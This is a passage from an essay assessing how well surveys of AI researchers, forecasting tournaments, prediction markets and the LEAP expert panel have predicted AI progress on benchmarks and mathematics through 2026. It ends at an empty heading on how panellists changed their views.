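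How well they knew which tasks would come first is less clear. Someone who knew the overall rate in advance (ten of 32, or 31%) and gave every task that probability would have scored about 0.21, only slightly worse than the researchers. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody knew the rate in advance. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, which worsened the score to 0.31, but he did this only once. With his rounded probabilities (24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%), the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The researchers' ordering was better than chance, though by less than his single shuffle suggests.

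Levermore acknowledges that laboratories may have done some of the tasks without telling anyone, that several of his judgements were subjective, and that rounding probabilities down made the forecasts look more cautious than they were. He found no evidence on whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so over decades. He also found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

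The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same forecasts separately and called them "just right". By his count, the researchers predicted six tasks too late and six too early. In his table, AI achieved the first six four or five years before their median forecast dates, and five other tasks within about a year of theirs. Respondents had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and he marks that task as done that year. Their 90% ranges were wrong only for the video game Angry Birds, which AI had not mastered by the end of the range.

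Round numbers may explain some of this success. In Alexander's table, 15 of the 32 median dates fall in 2026, exactly ten years after the survey. Respondents seem to have answered "ten years" for many tasks that sounded difficult but possible, from assembling any Lego set to transcribing accented speech. Such an answer can be nearly right even if the respondent knows little about the task.

### Doubts about the 2022 answers

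The second round gives more reason for suspicion. AI Impacts put the same questions to a similar group, of whom about 6% had also answered in 2016. Alexander counts nine tasks that AI had completed by 2023. All nine came before their median dates, which is unsurprising because the earliest median date for any task was 2024. But eight of them also came before the year by which respondents had given them a 10% chance. Even if all 32 tasks had had a 10% chance of arriving that soon, only about three should have done so.

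AI had completed three of the nine tasks before the survey began. A poker program called Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but respondents in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. In 2021, AI had also learned to sort unfamiliar objects into classes and to write simple Python programs, both of which respondents expected in 2025. The organisers had kept these tasks so that the two surveys would match.

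Alexander considers whether respondents may have assumed that every task on the list was still unsolved, and so read the tasks as harder than they were. He tests this using ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed and, judges ruled, completed five more of the tasks. No system had done these five when respondents answered, so respondents would have been right to assume they were unsolved. The median forecasts for how long the five would take were four, five, five, nine and ten years.

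Respondents also predicted the order of the tasks poorly. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks they expected soonest and the ones that AI completed. They expected AI to beat Angry Birds first, but it had still not done so when he wrote.

Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. He says that in both rounds they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, middling ones five to ten years away and hard ones about fifty years away. In 2016 those estimates happened to be about right. By 2022 many of the middling tasks were months away or already done, so the same estimates were far off.

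He checks this by comparing the two sets of dates. The dates would not have moved if respondents had kept their original forecasts, and would have moved six years later if respondents had kept predicting the same number of years ahead. The median shift was three years. The 2022 medians also cluster on round numbers, with 16 of the 32 exactly five years ahead and six exactly ten years ahead.

But the habit can't be the whole explanation, since respondents had cut many of their predicted waits from ten years to five. They also moved some of the most distant dates much closer, from 2066 to 2037 for proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals, from 2051 to 2027 for the Putnam university mathematics competition, and from 2046 to 2032 for writing a best-selling novel. The new date for theorems was more accurate but still more than a decade too late.

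Alexander grades two tasks inconsistently, though the contrast he draws between the rounds holds under either consistent grading. He counts transcribing accented speech and building a 3D scene from video as done when scoring the 2016 round but not when scoring the 2022 round. If both count as done, the 2022 respondents' forecasts were too late on eleven tasks, not nine. If neither does, the 2016 respondents' forecasts were too late on four tasks and too early on six, a slight lean toward optimism.

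### Tasks that AI has since completed

The table below combines tasks from the last three rounds. The 2022 dates are the medians in Alexander's table, and the completion dates up to 2023 are from his grading. The 2023 dates come from averaged distributions, so small differences between rounds may reflect the method. The 2024 figure is from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

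| Task | Round | Even odds by | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at World Series of Poker level | 2022 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write Python code for algorithms such as quicksort | 2022 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2022 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Learn to sort lists far longer than those in training | 2022 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2026 | 2022 |
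| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Give good answers where no answer is definitely correct | 2022 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2022 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2022 | 2037 | 2026 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2023 | 2045 | 2026 |
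| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2024 | about 2054 | 2026 |

The largest misses are in mathematics. The 2024 respondents answered 21 months before OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Under the survey's definition of "feasible", the milestone was perhaps nine months away when they answered. If the 2023 and 2024 figures are comparable, the forecast for this milestone also moved about four years later between the two rounds, while the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved five years earlier.

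The evidence on the theorem forecast includes more than a single famous result. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 in one day.

Two coding tasks from the 2023 round are harder to date, because companies don't usually announce the first time an agent completes a job like these. The tasks were to build a payment-processing website from scratch and to download and fine-tune an open language model unaided, and respondents gave AI at least even odds of being able to do each by 2028. AI agents were doing work of similar difficulty well before then. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions, and the agents did all the engineering themselves. Both forecasts were therefore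 probably too late, but by two or three years at most, a much smaller miss than the ones in mathematics.

In 2023 respondents gave AI even odds of being able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper by 2042, a task it may not have completed yet. In the same experiment, Kirgis and colleagues showed the agents' papers to the researchers who had originally worked on the two questions, and they rejected both papers. Two questions are too few to show whether another system would succeed, or the same one on another topic. The result does suggest that in mid-2026 agents lacked research judgement rather than programming skill.

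Grace and colleagues list six tasks that the 2023 respondents placed more than ten years away. The two they put furthest off were proving publishable theorems and solving famous open problems in mathematics, and AI has done both. They gave earlier dates for writing a machine learning paper, replicating one, wiring a new house and working out the physical laws of a virtual world.

Answers to another question in 2023 suggest the same thing. Grace and colleagues asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the natural and social sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56) and management (49). AI's mastery of some of the work doesn't prove these answers wrong, because the question was about whole occupations, and programmers and mathematicians still have jobs.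 But many of these AI researchers seem to have considered work close to their own unusually safe from automation.

The table leaves out unfinished tasks, so it makes the forecasters look more cautious than they were. Researchers in the first round were too optimistic about tasks including StarCraft, Angry Birds, telephone banking and folding laundry, which were still unfinished in 2023 although their forecast dates had passed. Forecasts about games are also hard to check, because respondents predicted what a laboratory could do if it chose to. If a laboratory has no interest in Angry Birds, there is no evidence of whether it could win.

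A fairer test than Levermore's, which had only eight tasks with a forecast chance of 50% or more, is now possible because 28 of the 32 median dates from the 2016 survey fall by the end of 2026. The four later dates are for proving theorems, the Putnam competition, writing a best-selling novel and decoding an unknown language. AI achieved at least one of these, proving theorems, about forty years early. A full score would weigh misses like that against any games and physical tasks that are still unfinished.

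### From tasks to HLMI dates

Accuracy on the task forecasts did not last from one survey round to the next, which makes it less reassuring about the HLMI forecasts. The 2016 and 2022 respondents came from the same two conferences and answered the same questions. The 2016 group looked well calibrated after six years, but the 2022 group had missed badly within a year, so the 2016 record was a poor guide to the 2022 dates even for the next few months.

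The tasks were also not independent tests, since ChatGPT completed five of them at once and the two mathematics milestones were reached within weeks of each other.

HLMI also depends on the tasks that are hardest to automate. It arrives only when machines can do every task, so the last task to be automated sets its date. A panel could be right about typical tasks and far off on the last few. For the same reason, the early results in mathematics don't show that 2042 is too late a forecast for HLMI. If robots can't wire a house or nurse a patient until 2060, HLMI can't arrive before then, even if AI can prove theorems much sooner.

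The 2024 dates are also hard to reconcile. The group gave even odds of HLMI by 2042 but put the solution of a famous open mathematics problem twelve years later. Machines that can do every task better than people should also be better at mathematics. They could still need years to solve problems that people have failed to solve, so the two dates don't strictly contradict each other, but twelve years is a long time to fail at every problem on the list. More likely, respondents judged the two questions separately and never compared their answers.

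Even the arrival of HLMI would only weakly test the 2023 forecast. That forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so it is consistent with arrival in 2030 or in 2065. A series of intermediate tasks would be a better test, but such a series is getting harder to compile. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) observes that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently call out of reach for long.

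## Forecasting tournaments with scored questions

When Levermore and Alexander graded the surveys of AI researchers, they had to judge whether a laboratory could have done a task. Tournament organisers try to settle how a question will be judged before anyone answers it. For example, they ask for the highest published score on a particular set of mathematics problems by a particular day, rather than when AI will be good at mathematics. Forecasters usually give probabilities for the whole range of possible results, and the organisers score them on how much probability they gave to the actual result.

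Scoring also gives forecasters a reason to put effort into their answers. Tournaments often pay for accuracy, while AI Impacts paid every respondent the same amount. One of the tournaments below lasted four months.

### Steinhardt's forecasts on MATH and MMLU

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a forecasting contest with superforecasters at Hypermind, a forecasting company. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, paid for it. Two of the six questions were about language models, and *Language models surprised us* (Ajeya and Piper, 2023) compares the forecasts with the results.

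Both questions used benchmarks from projects led by one of Steinhardt's graduate students. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from practice exams in many subjects, so guessing earns about 25%. MATH consists of free-response problems from competitions for strong high-school students.

| Benchmark | Best score before the contest | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
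| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

On MMLU, models gained 24 points when the forecasters had expected 13. The forecasters had given very little chance to a score as high as 68%. On MATH, models gained 43 points, about seven times the expected gain. The forecasters had thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, and the models scored 30 points above that.

Few people seem to have expected more. The paper that introduced MATH reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and argued that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Steinhardt found the superforecasters' forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025 surprisingly high, and wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have reached 50%. The superforecasters did better than a "no change" baseline on both benchmarks. They foresaw a large improvement on MATH but expected it to take about three years longer than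 it did.

The size of the miss on MATH also depends on the release date of the paper describing Minerva, the model that scored 50%. It came out on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%, although the Minerva paper mentions an unpublished result of about 20%. If the paper had come out two days later, the question would have resolved at 7% and the forecast of 13% would have been too high. The narrow range is harder to excuse than the central forecast. One paper could raise the best score by 40 points, so forecasters should have given more probability to a jump, whether or not it came before the deadline.

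Steinhardt did much better the next time. In mid-2022 he published his own forecasts for July 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. Both are close to the middle. But this was one person answering two questions, just after a large surprise on the same benchmarks. The percentiles also don't measure how wide his ranges were, and results will often fall near the middle of very wide ranges.

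### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger tournament from Metaculus, with prize money and 111 questions about AI progress, not all of them about benchmarks. The questions had time horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously, and Open Philanthropy published an analysis of how accurate Metaculus's combined forecasts on them had been.

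Some questions asked about benchmark scores, and others about computing, such as how much performance a dollar would buy in the best graphics chip. The rest asked how many papers researchers would post in various subfields of machine learning, or about economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

To test for bias, the analysis finds the percentile at which each result fell in the forecast distribution, as Steinhardt did for his own forecasts. If forecasters are unbiased and calibrated, these percentiles will spread evenly between 0 and 100. If most are above 50, forecasters have underestimated progress. (The analysis reverses the scale for measures on which a lower number means faster progress.)

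Across all 69 questions, the percentiles showed no evidence of bias, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both computing and the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but that could be due to chance.

The evidence that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks is easier to interpret than the evidence that they overestimated everything else. Together, these results could mean that AI improved surprisingly fast on tests while its influence elsewhere lagged behind, but Open Philanthropy raises several doubts about this reading. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines have no graphics chips. The number of papers over six months may depend more on conference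 deadlines than on growth in the field. Graphics chips also became unusually expensive in those years because of supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

Metaculus scored these forecasts with a logarithmic rule:

score = log (probability density the forecast gave to the true value ÷ density under an even spread)

A forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the possible range scores zero, and higher scores are better. The average in the tournament was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions that asked for a quantity or date. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. The AI questions may have been harder. Many of them also closed to new forecasts more than a year before their answers were due, which is unusual for Metaculus, but scores within the tournament were no worse on questions with a longer wait.

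Scores didn't improve with the number of forecasters either. Each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and averaging even 25 forecasts removes most of the error that forecasters don't share.

Some of the ranges were too narrow. When the forecasters were too optimistic, the true value was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th. If they had been well calibrated, it would have fallen between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

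Forecasts scored higher on an earlier, smaller set of Metaculus questions. Top forecasters from the site and AI safety experts answered these in late 2019 and early 2020, and averaged 1.77 on the questions about quantities and dates. Only 11 of those had resolved, so luck or easier questions may explain much of the higher average.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most ambitious of these tournaments between June and October 2022. It wanted to know whether people with opposing views on catastrophic risks could persuade each other, and whether accurate short-term forecasters held different views about the distant future. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written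 arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The superforecasters had a strong record on shorter-range questions. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The 2022 tournament asked them to forecast years or decades ahead.

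Participants last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to four AI results. One of the four involves QuALITY, a benchmark that tests whether a model can answer questions about long texts.

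| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These seem to be the probabilities of a result at least as good, or as early, as the actual one. If so, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many such questions, so both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The experts were less surprised. All four results fell between the experts' 5th and 95th percentiles, but the Olympiad result fell outside that range for the superforecasters.

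On climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

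Superforecasters predicted less change than experts in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on these two climate questions. Their advantage on climate may therefore reflect a general habit of expecting little change more than any insight into hydrogen or carbon capture. Likewise, the experts' advantage on AI could reflect a general tendency to expect rapid technical change rather than a better understanding of language models.

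### Overall accuracy and simple rules

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering within their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

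Yet individual participants didn't beat either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. So the result doesn't imply that the rules would have forecast AI well. Predicting no change would have done very badly on the Olympiad question.

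Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If scores were normally distributed, that would be like moving from the 50th percentile of participants to the 84th. There is weak evidence that the median forecast was slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend.

Combined forecasts have done well elsewhere too. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* reports that the platform's combined forecast beat 99.5% of entrants in a large yearly contest in 2023 and 97.7% in 2024. Those contests covered many subjects, so forecasters' errors had more chance to cancel. On AI benchmarks, most of the 2022 participants seem to have been wrong in the same direction, which taking the median can't correct.

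Discussion may sometimes have made the forecasts worse. One question asked what the most expensive AI training run would cost in 2030. Ajeya and Piper report that the two groups' forecasts were between about $100 million and $180 million, which they thought far too low. They expected a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025. A reader, Lukas Finnveden, found in the tournament's full report that the experts had started much higher than the superforecasters but lowered their forecasts after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little. Participants arguing for low figures wrote that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years and that large companies were cutting costs. The question is still open, but AI companies now spend so much more on computing that the experts' initial forecasts look more accurate than their final ones.

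### What four AI questions can establish

Four questions are very few for a verdict on how well anyone forecasts AI. How few depends on how closely the results are related.

If a group is calibrated, the probability it gave to a result at least as good as the real one is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the four questions were independent, the chance that four such probabilities add up to S or less would be S⁴/24, for S up to 1. The experts' probabilities add up to 0.985 and the superforecasters' to 0.389, which gives chances of about 4% and 0.1%. On this calculation, bad luck is unlikely to explain the experts' low total and very unlikely to explain the superforecasters'.

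But the questions were not independent. A better language model usually scores higher on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY at once, and progress on MATH probably helps with Olympiad problems. If a single cause determined all four results, they would amount to one observation, and a calibrated group would get an average of 24.6% or lower about a quarter of the time and 9.7% or lower about a tenth of the time. The right figure for each group is somewhere between this one and the one that assumes independence. The evidence that the superforecasters were too cautious about these benchmarks is therefore fairly strong, and the evidence that the experts were too cautious is weaker.

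Forecasters also underestimated benchmark progress in the two earlier tournaments, which strengthens the case. But these tournaments aren't fully separate evidence. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament, and all three tournaments covered the years when language models improved suddenly. Someone forecasting from 2021 or 2022 could have been wrong on most of these questions because they missed that one change.

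The tournaments suggest that good forecasters in 2021 and 2022 expected language models to improve on tests more slowly than the models actually did. They don't show that forecasters always underestimate AI, and the Metaculus results on computing and papers point the other way. They are also weak evidence on whether experts generally forecast AI better than superforecasters. Experts gave higher probabilities on all four questions, but if a single judgement about language models shaped those answers, the four results count as little more than one.

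### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The institute had hoped that accuracy on early questions would help identify whose views on long-term risk deserved more trust, but so far it has not. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

If the most accurate participants had mostly been worried about AI, or mostly unworried, that would have been some reason to favor their view. The scores showed no such link, but that doesn't make the two sides equally credible. Only 38 questions had resolved, many had little to do with AI, and luck affects anyone's score on so few. Random error in the scores pulls their correlation with opinion toward zero, even when skill and opinion are related. Karger and colleagues had warned before the tournament began that early questions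 might reveal little about long-run risks.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including some on labour-force participation and on software's share of the US economy. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The question can be settled clearly, but the answer depends on Bostrom's judgement as well as on the technology.

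### A million forecasts on four platforms

Much larger collections of forecasts exist for subjects other than AI. In autumn 2026, the psychologist Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and four colleagues published a *PNAS* study of 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The first three are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar costs 70 cents, traders are in effect giving the event a 70% chance.

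The forecasts covered ten years and twelve subject areas, with horizons from hours to years. The study's preprint, *The knowability of the future*, reports that the forecasts were highly calibrated. The economist Alex Tabarrok was impressed but unsurprised, and in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026) he counts the wide range of subjects as one of the study's strengths.

Calibration was already good after the first quarter of a contract's life, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). Forecasts became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because people got better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. According to the same account, the platforms overestimated the probability of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of events connected with elections.

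Forecasts about technology erred in the opposite direction from those about AI benchmarks. Technology is a much wider category, and many of its contracts ask whether an event will happen by a deadline, so people can expect too many such events and still underestimate how high a model will score on a test. In the Metaculus tournament, the same crowd's forecasts were too low on benchmarks and too high on other measures.

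Good calibration over a million forecasts is also weak evidence of good calibration on a small subject within them. In an interview with the Israeli newspaper Globes, *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*, Gilead said that 80% of the questions concerned sport and economics. Suppose that 1,000 of the forecasts were about AI benchmarks, and that the platforms gave a 10% chance to results that happened half the time. The AI forecasts would be terribly calibrated, but the additional events would change the overall frequency by only 0.04 percentage points.

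Sports forecasters also have advantages that AI forecasters lack. Teams play each other every week under the same rules, so bettors get quick feedback and have long records. Gilead told Globes that accuracy falls as the event gets further away. He and his colleagues compared the platforms' Brier scores with those of a coin toss, which is easy to beat, and with other baselines. The study is good evidence that crowds can put sensible probabilities on familiar kinds of events. The AI forecasters of 2021 and 2022 had to judge how far a new kind of system would improve within a few years, with hardly any comparable cases to learn from.

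## Panels running since 2025 and the results of 2026

Forecasters who have joined panels since 2025 had already watched language models improve for years, while those in the 2021 and 2022 tournaments answered before ChatGPT existed. Some of the newer forecasts can now be checked. The largest set of these forecasts comes from LEAP, which began its first survey in June 2025. Around the start of that year, the website AI Digest asked 421 people what AI would achieve by the end of 2025.

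### How LEAP works

LEAP launched with 339 experts: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the Forecasting Research Institute wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. The panel also includes superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

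Each survey has five or six questions, and panellists explain their answers in writing. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys and adds prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median superforecaster spent 90, compared with 16 minutes for the typical respondent to the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Panellists see the rules for resolving each question and recent data, such as the best score so far. But titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that many misread the question on progress scenarios.

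About 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's lists took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, while staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the main results hardly changed.

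For many quantities, panellists give a median and 25th and 75th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues used these to separate each person's own uncertainty from disagreement between people. Across the first three surveys, uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the total variation.

### LEAP forecasts and the latest results

The table compares LEAP forecasts with results up to autumn 2026. All but two of the forecasts are expert medians. Todd reports the other two, and he attributes the forecast for work hours in 2025 to most forecasters and the revenue forecast to superforecasters.

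| Question | Date | Forecast | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 2026 | 14% | at least 33% |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | end of 2030 | 33% | at least 33% |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI | end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
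| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI | 2030 | 18% | not yet due |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | by 2030 | 20% chance | solved in September 2026 |
| The same | by 2040 | 60% chance | solved in September 2026 |

The table may make the panel look somewhat more cautious than it will turn out to be, because the only 2030 forecasts that can be proved wrong by 2026 are those that were too low. Most of LEAP's longer-range forecasts are still unresolved, including those that AI will use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and that driverless cars will provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips.

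FrontierMath consists of original problems that can take a specialist hours or days to solve. The best AI score was 19% in mid-2025, when LEAP asked experts and the public to forecast the best score by the end of 2030. A quarter of the experts expected 60% or less, and 23% expected at least 90%. The public's median forecast was 50%. AI passed the experts' median more than four years before the end of 2030.

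Part of the rise may come from a change in the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a new version in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. LEAP's question covered the first three of the benchmark's four tiers, and Epoch AI corrected 123 of the original 300 problems in those tiers and removed five. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a perfect solver would have scored about 57% on the old version. Some errors were probably less serious, so the ceiling may have been higher. The score of about 40% at the end of 2025 and the later 94% are therefore not quite comparable.

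The miss on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, came faster but involved fewer problems. Experts gave their forecasts between 20 November and 20 December 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on one quarter's problems, the level the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. A reader noted in a comment under the post that this set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while each of the four best earlier models had solved one. Todd reports a score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15. The two figures may refer to different sets, since the benchmark's problems change. Both are far above 14%, but in a set of 15, each extra solution adds nearly seven percentage points.

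Experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from April's 1.5 hours, it would have reached that length only in late November, so the panel and the trend were both too slow.

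Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog by a specialist who now works at METR, describes the same experience. Its author made predictions for 2026 on 14 January and within weeks considered those on software engineering much too conservative.

The forecast for work hours was too low for a different reason. Panellists saw a figure of 2% for November 2024, taken from an early version of a study. A later version put the share of work hours between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues use the midpoint, 4.1%. People who forecast 4% for the end of 2025 therefore expected the share to double, but their forecast was almost the same as the revised figure for 2024. If the 5.7% that Todd reports is comparable, the share grew by about 40%, so the panel overestimated growth but started from too low a figure. The forecast error is also smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements.

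### Mathematics in 2026

When LEAP asked about the Millennium Prize problems in 2025, mathematicians had solved one of the seven since the Clay Mathematics Institute announced them in 2000. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

The middle half of the experts gave the event a 10% to 50% chance of happening by the end of 2030. The median forecast of 20% has a squared error of 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Spread evenly over the period, 20% is about 4% a year, and the event happened within roughly the first year.

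The panel still did better than the AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024. LEAP's experts thought a solution more likely than not by 2040, while the AI researchers gave even odds only by about 2054. Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions, because LEAP counted AI substantially helping human mathematicians, while AI Impacts asked for a solution without more human input. The LEAP panellists also answered more than half a year later.

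Todd gave only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, although his forecasts for mathematics benchmarks were higher than most. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas. So a panellist could have foreseen the FrontierMath scores and still been surprised by the September result.

### When AI would match superforecasters

LEAP has also asked its panellists when AI would forecast more accurately than superforecasters. The question used ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. AI systems answer questions about future events, and the institute compares their accuracy with that of superforecasters who took part in 2024. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat this standard by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

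The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, collects recent information, combines forecasts from several language models and has another model review their reasoning.

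ForecastBench uses two kinds of question. Some are about data series such as share prices, and AI had matched the superforecasters on these in May. Others come from forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. In July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the platform questions too.

The LEAP question may not have resolved, because it requires AI to beat superforecasters rather than match them. The test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, which means only that the data didn't show a difference. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model at the time, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, which would close the gap in 15 months. From this simple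 trend, the institute projected parity for late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The projected date was earlier than any of the panel's medians.

Some panellists had chosen early dates because they thought the test favoured AI, for reasons listed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). The human forecasts all come from a single exercise, so AI systems answer different questions and the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Quick access to data helps on many questions. The institute also tests several systems every two weeks, so one is more likely to pass by luck.

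Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, rejected the July result. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters usually discuss questions and revise their answers. It also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so a system could score well by copying the market. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute itself acknowledges that comparisons with the 2024 forecasts become less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

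Metaculus has professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions each season, which avoids comparing AI with old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer lead was far from statistically significant. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI could pass the professionals by mid-2027.

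Good human forecasters still have some advantages over bots. In Wilson's ranking of individuals, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so the close result depends on choosing the best bots. But an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and Hindustan Times reports that other AIs came second and fifth.

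AI systems may be weaker on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found AI significantly less accurate on them. Policymakers often need this kind of forecast to judge what would follow from a decision.

### How panellists changed their views

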